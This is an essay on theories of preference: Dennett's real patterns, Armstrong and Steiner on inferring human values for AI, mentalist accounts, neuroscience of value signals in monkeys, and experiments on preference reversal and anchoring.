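Dennett explains when a pattern is real using frames of 900 dots, printed in ten rows of ninety. In each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and the printing program then adds random errors. We can always transmit a frame as a "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

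We can calculate how many errors a pattern can contain and still shorten the description of a frame. Identifying k wrong dots among 900 takes about log₂ C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of ways to choose them. This is about 70 bits for 9 wrong dots and about 725 for 225, a quarter of the frame, so describing the bars and listing the errors still takes fewer bits than the 900 needed to list every dot. For 450 wrong dots it is about 895 bits, and adding the description of the bars and the number of errors brings the total to at least 900, so there is no saving.

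Often we can ignore the exceptions. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the colour of the next dot by using the bars, expects to lose now and then, and still gets rich. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder on each prediction, so Jones may earn just as much. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten legal moves, but even this is a great help.

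He then shows that wants can be patterns of this kind in a world where nothing is hidden. In John Horton Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. At each step, a square stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. But people who watch the grid soon start talking about "gliders", small shapes that move diagonally across it, and "eaters" that consume them.

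In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such shapes, on a grid of roughly ten trillion squares, and program it to play chess. An observer who realised what it was doing could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Otherwise she would have to calculate the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Attributing a desire for checkmate to the computer makes prediction vastly easier, even though the desire is nothing over and above the squares and their rules.

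Dennett also thinks that such patterns can be causes, which some revealed preference theorists deny. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw people more reliably in New York than in Tokyo. We can predict this better from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from its colour or lettering. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

An interpreter can answer part of Stich's criticism by treating the boy at the lemonade stand as rational and the wrong change as noise. But the boy's mistakes are not random. An interpreter who knows that he is bad at sums can predict that he will get the change wrong again tomorrow, so her description is better if it includes this weakness. It then needs a flawed planner as well as beliefs and desires.

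The account also allows two interpretations of the same person to be equally good. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They sometimes predict different things, and over the years each is right about as often as the other. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat the event as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires. He accepts that some interpretations can be refuted, because an interpreter who has to invent stranger and stranger beliefs to save a reading has lost. A lasting tie also requires that neither interpreter can learn from the other's successes. Such ties may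 be rare, but Dennett claims only that they are possible.

### The thermostat

Dennett accepts that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. We can say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Many people find this absurd. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) agrees with much of Dennett's approach but thinks that it needs a rule to exclude such cases.

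Bennett asks why we should ever explain behaviour by wants if a chemical explanation exists, since chemistry is deeper and more precise. Dennett sometimes answers that we don't know the chemistry, and often writes as if we needed no reason. Bennett has a better answer. An animal may stalk a rabbit in one place, dig in another and wait by a burrow in a third. These episodes begin with different sensations and involve different movements, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. But each time, the animal did something that it could do to get food. Under Bennett's "unity condition", we may talk of wants only when doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

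He contrasts this with an animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the animal wants food. The same is true of the thermostat and of Alexander's robot, which fires whenever a blue reading passes a threshold. If the robot also smashed the projector, removed the lens and painted over blue walls, only a desire for less blue would unite its actions, and we would have a reason to attribute that desire to it.

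Animals make mistakes, so Bennett also includes situations that, to the animal's senses, merely resemble ones in which it could get food. An animal that catches flies can still count as wanting food when it snaps up a piece of bark blowing past.

Bennett thinks that we can use the same condition to decide which want to attribute. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want its companions to climb a tree, or to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it cries not only when they would climb but also when they could use the information in other ways, the cases have the leopard in common, which supports attributing the second want.

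Dennett's test for real patterns does not by itself rule out attributing wants to a thermostat. "It wants the room at 65" is far shorter than a record of every movement of the switch, but "the switch closes below 65 degrees" is just as short and doesn't refer to wants. Bennett in effect requires a description in terms of wants to do better than the simplest mechanical description, as well as the raw data. This seems a better test, and it leaves less to the observer's choice. Bennett would like Dennett to drop the word "stance", because it makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is.

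### Predicting people and serving them

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Stuart Armstrong holds that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation of A that we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

Armstrong distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we take to predict what someone will do, from what he calls the preference stance, which we take to find out what they want so that we can give it to them. The preference stance allows that people may pursue their preferences badly. A description can therefore be good for predicting what someone will do but bad for working out what to give them. One observer may say that the man with the allergy wants chocolate more than he minds hives. Another may say that he would rather avoid the hives but gives in to temptation. They might predict the same purchases for the rest of his life, but if they did his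 shopping, only the first would buy him chocolate.

Interpretations of the same behaviour can even attribute opposite preferences. A woman who skilfully pursues a good life behaves just like someone who wants a bad one but is so incompetent that she gets the opposite every time. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that we cannot tell the two apart even if we favour simpler explanations.

Almost everyone finds the second reading of her crazy. Armstrong's explanation is that we evolved a capacity for empathy, which leads us to model other people on ourselves. Since we all use much the same method, we mostly agree about people's preferences, which makes them look like facts. The method also predicts people well. He suspects this is because our goals, our ideas about those goals and our expectations of one another evolved together. But the method is simple only to those who already have it, just as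 "Thor is angry" seems a simple theory of lightning only to someone who already has a model of anger. Armstrong writes that a superintelligent AI might predict us perfectly and still conclude that we are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

The commenter Veedrac, whose earlier remark had prompted *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, was not convinced. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. Some things are objectively hotter than others, even though we can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways. Scales that give hotter things lower numbers are just as simple as scales that give them higher ones. On this view, the fact that many functions can represent someone's preferences shows only that modelling them requires arbitrary choices.

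Davidson had already used temperature to make a similar point. As Dennett reports, Davidson thought that two interpretations of a person might differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, and so describe the same reality. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because his two interpreters of Ella can make different predictions, whereas switching between the two scales never changes a prediction about when water freezes. Armstrong's pairs raise a different problem for the analogy, because they yield the same predictions but have opposite implications for how to help someone.

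We can tell which direction on a temperature scale is hotter because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. Anders Celsius originally used 0 for boiling water and 100 for freezing, but anyone who knew this could still use his scale to find the warmer of two rooms. Veedrac needs a comparable fact that shows the direction of a person's preferences without assuming that the person is competent. The best candidate is how things feel. Veedrac asks whether an outside observer who fully understood conscious experience would still find no specific preferences in us.

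Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any preferences. He thinks it is enough that we can partly define our preferences through empathy and self-reflection, and that we would have to build human empathy into an AI before it could interpret us as we interpret ourselves. Veedrac's argument about agony seems stronger, because it is hard to believe that a woman's aversion to agony is merely a convenient way of looking at her. But this makes her preference depend on a state of mind, which does not support the view that preferences are only interpretations of behaviour. Appealing to states of mind also leaves some cases unsettled. The man with the allergy enjoys chocolate and suffers from the hives, and we could know exactly how both feel without knowing whether, overall, he prefers to eat the chocolate.

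### Whether people have True Values

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts, applies similar ideas to AI systems that learn what people value. It starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once somebody tries to maximise it. If trainers reward dolphins for every piece of litter they collect, the dolphins may learn to tear litter into smaller pieces. Here the trainers know that they want a clean pool. People often think about AI in the same way, supposing that humans have "True Values", that the AI learns an approximation to them, and that the approximation diverges from them when the AI maximises it.

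Steiner denies that there are any True Values for the approximation to match. People are physical systems, and to infer a person's preferences, we have to choose a model of her and of her environment. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he suggests that even the exact state of his brain is compatible with different conclusions about what he wants. He thinks these can all be acceptable models of the same person, like the two interpretations of Ella, rather than competing guesses at a single truth. We can therefore compare inferred values only with other inferred values.

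Steiner still needs to explain how an AI could go wrong about us. It might model people in a way that they would reject, or settle disagreements between models in a way that they dislike. It might also change the world so much that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. The first two explanations are circular, because the AI has to infer what people would reject or dislike in the same way it infers everything else they want. Steiner accepts this circularity.

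One objection is that values could exist even if they are very hard to infer. Surveyors who measure a seabed from a ship have to choose a model to fill the gaps between their soundings, and their maps may disagree, but there is still a seabed. Steiner's remark about his brain partly answers this. The surveyors could settle their dispute by draining the sea, whereas he thinks that we might know every physical fact about a person and still have several acceptable models of her. If he is right, the analogy fails. But his claim needs a separate argument, because the difficulty of inferring values is not an argument for it. Anyone who thinks that preferences are particular brain states will deny his claim.

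Even without True Values, some attributions could be facts. Suppose that a woman prefers a warm bed to a night in the rain on every acceptable model of her, but that she would want to live for a thousand years on only some of them. We could say that the first preference is a fact about her and that the second question has no answer. This would fit Steiner's aim of having an AI end up somewhere within the range of values that we can reasonably attribute to people. It would also concede the case of agony to Veedrac. But we would first have to exclude the model on which she loves the rain and is so bad at pursuing what she wants that she always stays dry. Her behaviour is consistent with that model, and her protests would exclude it only if we had already interpreted them charitably.

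## The view that preferences are mental states that cause choice

A mentalist would say that the model in which the woman loves the rain is false, even if nothing she does could refute it. On this view, a preference is a real mental state, conscious or not, that exists before she chooses and helps cause her choice. An observer who attributes a preference to her is therefore right or wrong about her mental state.

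### Total comparative evaluations

Daniel Hausman (2012) defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. He argues that we cannot define them by choices, or by what the agent expects to benefit her. For example, a voter may prefer that one party control the Senate while correctly believing that it will make no difference to her own life.

These evaluations are subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them. They are total because they take into account everything that bears on her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. In everyday speech, a woman might say that she would have preferred to stay at home but went to her uncle's party because she had promised. In Hausman's sense she preferred to go, since the promise counts towards the ranking too.

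Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, replies that economists don't need an explicit definition of this kind. He also takes Hausman to mean that people form their rankings by weighing every consideration, which would be an enormous mental feat. Hausman denies this, saying that people may base a total ranking on a whim and abandon it when they think it over. Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything. He treats such rankings as idealisations, which may be reasonable for someone choosing from a shortlist of cars.

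Hausman argues against the revealed preference theorist that people have preferences about things they never choose between. A voter chooses which box to mark, not who wins, yet to predict her vote we need to know whom she wants to win. Thoma could reply that preferences also include what people *would* choose. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction. Suppose nobody has ever offered him a choice between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and we predict that he would take the toast. We are then saying that he is now disposed to take it if he comes to believe he has the choice. He thinks a disposition that depends on belief in this way is already a mental state. A defender of Thoma might accept that he has this disposition but deny that it is a mental state.

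### The comparison with electrons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List point out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because theories in other sciences are often about more than the evidence for them. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots and pans they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived.

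Their own argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decision-making all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs, such as a utility function. Since every acceptable model of such a theory includes it, the theory could not be true without it.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that the things their best theories are committed to are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one.
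3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally treat preferences as real. Someone might grant that the utility function corresponds to something real but deny that this is a mental state. They reply that a state that motivates an agent's actions does what a preference does, which is at least a good sign that it is one.

Dietrich and List show why this view matters with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one from a bowl that holds a large, a medium and a small apple. When only the medium and the small one are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. He may be following a rule against taking the largest, or he may want his host to think well of him, and his choices fit either explanation. Dietrich and List think that one explanation can still be right and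 the other wrong, because they attribute different mental processes to him. We might find out which is right by asking him or by seeing what he does in other situations.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Many people violate the conditions that the standard theory places on preferences, as the Allais choices and the Dutch experiment show, and a critic could treat this as an independent reason to doubt the theory. Dietrich and List would say that a model may simplify a preference just as it may simplify a volcano. But a preference, unlike a volcano, cannot be observed without using the model. Their argument gives us reason to believe that something in people roughly plays the role of preferences, but less reason to believe that it has the form of a ranking.

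Another objection comes from Christopher Clarke, who argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) that if we define mental states by their roles, hypotheses about them amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, Dietrich and List would be claiming no more than a revealed preference theorist who counts dispositions. To claim more, a mentalist has to hold that what happens between input and output matters in its own right.

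### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine meant to show that it does matter. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in that time. Block imagines a very large team that lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team writes what his Aunt Bertha might say.

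The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth. Its replies will make sense whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He would still call Martians with a very different psychology from ours intelligent, and excludes only machines that work like this one.

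Nobody could build the machine as described. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to sort through, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

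Block's conclusion is about intelligence, but his example also works for preferences. Suppose that Aunt Bertha prefers trains to buses. The machine will say that it likes trains, recommend rail journeys and complain about coaches. In Bertha, a single state helps produce all these remarks, and changing it would change them all. A programmer who wanted the machine to favour buses would have to rewrite each relevant conversation separately. Anyone who agrees with Block should therefore accept that we could know everything an agent would do and still not know whether it has the preference.

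But by Dennett's test the pattern in the machine's remarks is real, because "It likes trains" describes them far more briefly than the list of conversations does. A strict revealed preference theorist can also say that the machine prefers trains, in their usual sense of "prefers". Block's example mainly appeals to people who already think that wanting something involves more than behaving in the right way.

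### Value signals in the monkey brain

If preferences are states that cause choices, neuroscientists may be able to find them. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. They worked out from the choices how much each juice was worth to the animal. If a monkey picks one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, for example, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple. The researchers could then express every offer in the same unit and compare its value with how fast each neuron fired.

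Some neurons did track these values. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory distinguishes three groups. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and "chosen juice" cells indicate which juice the monkey takes.

A second study, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), found that some neurons respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is. We would expect this if the brain gives each juice its own number. An animal that always picked the juice with the higher number could not have cyclic preferences.

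Other laboratories have found related signals. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two images in sequence, each representing a certain value. When the second image appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values. But neurons don't always encode the value of a particular good. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019) reports on 786 neurons recorded when the effort needed to get a juice also varied. Some followed the value of a particular juice, while others followed the value of the option that took more effort, or of the one that took less.

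All these results are correlations. A neuron that fires faster for a better offer might be responding to the monkey's attention, since better offers also attract more attention. To test whether the signals affect choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric currents through the region. Some currents shifted the monkeys' choices as if one of the offers had become more valuable, and strong currents disrupted both how the monkeys valued the offers and how they compared them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison while leaving the offer values unchanged. In mice, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence neurons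 in a similar region. The mice's choices became more variable, and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. Earlier work with rodents had given conflicting results.

This is good evidence that the region influences such choices. Padoa-Schioppa goes much further, saying in WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020) that the same circuit is responsible whenever a choice depends on subjective preferences, and probably plays a part even in choosing a career or a spouse. Experiments with juice cannot establish that. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* that even simple choices do not require the region when animals have experienced the values directly. They describe an alternative view, on which the region represents how a task is structured and the brain uses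 this to predict outcomes, including their value.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the more radical possibility that the brain doesn't represent value at all. They warn that the economic concept of value limits what we can learn about its neural basis. One difficulty is that researchers calculate an option's value from the animal's choices, so many processes that lead to a choice will correlate with that calculated value, even if none of them represents value.

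Stimulation doesn't fully remove this difficulty. Alexander's robot contains a signal that rises with the amount of blue in view, and raising it artificially would make the robot fire. The signal causes the shots, but it is a colour reading, not a ranking of worlds by how much blue they contain.

Neuroscientists often suppose that the brain computes an option's value when the animal encounters it, so a value signal need not come from a stored ranking either. A value computed this way still comes before the choice and can help cause it, as mentalism requires, but it may not have existed the day before. The brain may keep only the tastes and memories from which it computes a similar value the next day. If people's preferences also form this way, they might shift with how a question is worded.

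Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, so their view doesn't depend on neuroscientists finding a value signal. Like Dennett, they think we can predict a cat's trip to the kitchen far more easily from what it wants and believes than from its neurons. They accept neural evidence when it helps decide between psychological explanations, but think the explanations themselves belong at the level of beliefs and desires. This protects their mentalism from Hayden and Niv's argument, though it also means finding a value signal would do less to confirm it.

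### Wanting something and valuing it

An electric current that makes a monkey choose more grape juice seems to change what the monkey wants. People can disapprove of what they want. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, even while he wants to. Watson distinguishes a person's motivational system, whatever moves him to act, from his valuational system, which leads him to judge what would be best to do. For Watson, a free agent can act on those judgements.

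Hausman's total rankings do not capture this distinction. If the player knowingly hits his opponent, the desire that moved him counts towards his ranking, so on Hausman's account he preferred to do it, whereas Watson can say that he acted against his values.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposes that to value something is just to desire to desire it. An addict who wants a drug but hates wanting it doesn't value it. The man with the chocolate allergy may be like this, and if he asks his wife to hide the chocolate, that is some evidence that he is. Or he may be content with his craving and think the chocolate is worth the hives. These are different states of mind, even if they would lead him to buy the same chocolate.

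Watson had already criticised a similar proposal by Harry Frankfurt. A desire about a desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should determine what the person values instead of being just another of the conflicting desires. An addict brought up to be ashamed of every pleasure might want to be rid of his love of music too, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that he doesn't value music. Watson avoids the problem by basing values on judgements about what is worthwhile. But he then has to explain how such judgements move people to act, whereas Lewis treats valuing as a kind of desire.

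### Firms and committees

Economists apply the same models to firms, which have no minds in the ordinary sense. A mentalist cannot always find a firm's preferences in the minds of its managers, who may not care about the profit it pursues. Groups can also rank options in ways that none of their members does. Suppose a committee of three votes on plans A, B and C. From best to worst, one member ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the committee's ranking is cyclic even though each member's is transitive.

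Hausman accepts that his account covers only human preferences. The philosopher Francesco Guala persuaded him that we can also attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots if we understand preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, or on whatever plays the role of beliefs in such agents. These dispositions have different causes in different agents. Hausman therefore concedes that a theory of preferences as mental states is less general than one that identifies preferences with choices.

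Dietrich and List can count more things as preferences, because they identify mental states by what those states do. They mention firms among the agents to which economists apply the theory. If a board adopts a plan to expand abroad, and its departments consult the plan when they hire staff and set budgets, the plan motivates the firm's actions much as a preference motivates a person's. It also exists before those actions and helps to cause them. But this makes Clarke's objection harder to answer, because if a written plan can be a preference, a mentalist has to explain why the programmers' list in Block's machine cannot be one. One possible answer is that rewriting a single line of the plan would change what every department does.

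## The view that preferences are made at the moment of choice

Many psychologists doubt that a person's preferences usually exist before the choices they guide. They think that someone who has to choose between two options, or put a price on one, works out an answer on the spot from what she notices and remembers. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. If they are right, asking her in a different way may lead her to construct a different preference, and often there is no earlier ranking for an observer to find.

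### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safer bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 for the safer bet (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the riskier one (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2).

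In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted that many people would choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safer and a riskier bet in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The students had chosen the safer bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73 percent) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but asking more for the safer one, was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it.

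No utility function fits such answers. If a student's lowest price is $7 for the riskier bet and $4 for the safer one, he is indifferent between the riskier bet and $7, and between the safer bet and $4. Since he would rather have $7 than $4, he should choose the riskier bet.

Careless answers cannot explain the pattern either. Suppose that each student has one true preference, and sometimes misreports it by accident when choosing or when pricing. Let p be the chance that he truly prefers the safer bet. Four combinations of answers are possible, and the students gave them in these proportions:

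| | Safer bet priced higher | Riskier bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose riskier bet | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

If the slips are independent, their rates cancel out and p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)). With these figures, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so a single preference with random slips cannot produce the data.

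Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people process bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. Someone who prices an attractive bet starts with the prize and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a bet with a $16 prize more than that of a bet with an almost certain $4 prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point.

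Their second experiment, in which 66 students named the most they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs, supports this explanation. More students priced the riskier bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's prize, but this ratio had no effect on their choices. The losses affected choices but not prices. Students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the riskier bet had the larger loss, compared with 34 percent when it had the smaller loss. Reversals were less common with these buying prices than with selling prices. This is surprising under expected utility theory, which permits some reversals with buying prices but none with selling prices.

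In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They considered each bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before their final decision. Six students still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did.

The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. He described to the other five a money pump like the stamp collector's, in which a student buys the riskier bet at his own high price, swaps it for the safer one, which he prefers to play, and sells that back at his own lower price. Three of them then gave way, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Another student, M. K., said that the worth of a bet had changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

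Most of the eleven evidently did not want to stand by both answers. We can't tell from their willingness to revise which answer, if either, expressed a preference they had held before the experiment.

### Attempts to remove the reversals

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to show that these results were not a problem for economics. They varied the incentives and the procedure to test whether students had answered carelessly, been indifferent between the bets or misunderstood the task, and also considered that the students might distrust experiments run by psychologists. The reversals remained despite these changes to the experiment.

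Lichtenstein and Slovic had meanwhile repeated their work in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the casino's patrons also reversed their preferences, including on bets that lose money on average. So the effect is not limited to students or people unused to gambling.

Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether did make reversals less common in 1996. Their participants bid in auctions and adjusted their bids in response to the market price. One interpretation is that people have stable preferences but need practice to express them. Another is that the market gives them a price to agree on, whether or not it matches anything they wanted beforehand. To tell which interpretation is right, researchers need to know where the first price came from.

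### Prices that start from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates, and supplied the first price for each product themselves. Each student wrote down whether she would buy the product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. The students had an incentive to answer honestly because a random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase.

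Psychologists call an irrelevant number like this an anchor. Students with higher numbers offered more for every product. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet the students ranked the products within each category in much the same way. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

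Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose that a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her digits are 25, her ranges do not settle whether she should buy either bottle at $25. Once she decides, for whatever reason, that she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she treats that answer as a precedent for later ones and will say that the better wine is worth more.

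The students might have been unsure about the quality of the products, so the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. They asked 132 participants at MIT how much they would need to be paid to listen to it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Participants who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents asked for an average of 40 cents, while those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

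In another experiment, the effect persisted when groups of six to eight people bid in auctions for the chance to be paid to listen to noises. Bids moved closer together within each group, but groups with different anchors did not converge. On average, high-anchor groups received 59 cents per noise and low-anchor groups received 8 cents. This weakens the argument that trading helps people discover what they wanted all along, because the participants converged on prices that depended on a number from the experimenters.

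### How orderly choices can have an arbitrary source

The participants' prices for different lengths of noise look as if they came from a stable dislike of it. Across all groups, they asked for an average of 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60. We can write such prices as a × g(t), where t is the length of the noise, g rises with t, and a is a number that depends on the anchor. Doubling a doubles every price but keeps their order and ratios the same. Ariely and colleagues found that the ratios were about the same whichever anchor people had seen.

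A researcher who studies only one participant's prices therefore cannot tell that the level of those prices is arbitrary. Tests of revealed preference theory have the same limitation, because they compare a person's choices only with each other. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers her earlier choices and makes each new one fit them will never violate transitivity. She could get a perfect score on the consistency test that Choi and colleagues gave their Dutch participants. A utility function would fit her choices, but if she had started from another number, she would have chosen differently and a different function would have fitted equally well. Researchers can detect this arbitrariness only by assigning different starting points to comparable people.

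Orderly markets are even weaker evidence of stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 observation that even consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good, on average, when its price rose. Budget limits alone can therefore produce the response that economists often treat as a sign that people are weighing what goods are worth to them.

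The same three researchers drew a broader conclusion in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, named after the boy who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat. They argued that if people don't reliably know whether they like even a familiar activity, we cannot assume that voluntary trades make them better off. Their experiments with noise support this claim less than the one about prices, since everyone seems to have known that the noise was unpleasant.

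### Replications of the anchoring experiments

Other researchers have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with students in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. When 79 students named selling prices for six products, the correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. There was no clear effect on buying prices in a second group of students, and none at all for lotteries.

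Maniadis, Tufano and List later reported failing to replicate one of the experiments with noise. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. A result that is not statistically significant may still be compatible with the effect it was meant to test.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) is the most thorough attempt to reconcile the findings on buying prices. Yoon and colleagues ran three experiments and pooled their data with earlier studies. Anchors clearly affected buying prices in their experiments, by an amount near the middle of the range that others had reported. It made little difference whether the anchor came from a social security card or a computer, or whether the study took place in a classroom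 or a laboratory. They also found no sign that publication bias had produced the published effects. But they report that field experiments, in which people spend money in ordinary settings, have found weak effects or none.

Later studies also disagreed. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) tried to anchor the value people placed on a bottle of wine with an obviously random price, and failed in a large sample. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect. Anchors do seem able to change what people will pay, but the threefold differences in the original classroom experiment are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

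Yoon and colleagues also found that anchors work better when they fall among the prices people consider plausible. This fits the suggestion that people start with a range. It also limits how much they can be making up, since the range must be based on something.

### The improvising mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater makes the much more general claim that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences beneath their conscious thoughts. He argues that the mind improvises answers as it needs them, so fluently that people think they are reporting something that was already there. His evidence includes experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made.

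Chater compares real people with characters in novels. Readers can argue about what Anna Karenina really wanted when she threw herself under a train, but there is nothing to discover beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that if she had been real and had survived, her answers to questions would have been further interpretations of what she did.

He thinks each new thought draws on traces of earlier ones, so people develop habits and a recognisable character rather than improvising at random. Precedent plays a similar role in Ariely's experiments, but on a much smaller scale. But those experiments are a narrow basis for the general thesis, because someone who has no stored price for a keyboard may still have hated loud noises since childhood.

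### Fixed tastes

George Stigler and Gary Becker took nearly the opposite view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. If someone's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or in the person's income, knowledge or abilities.

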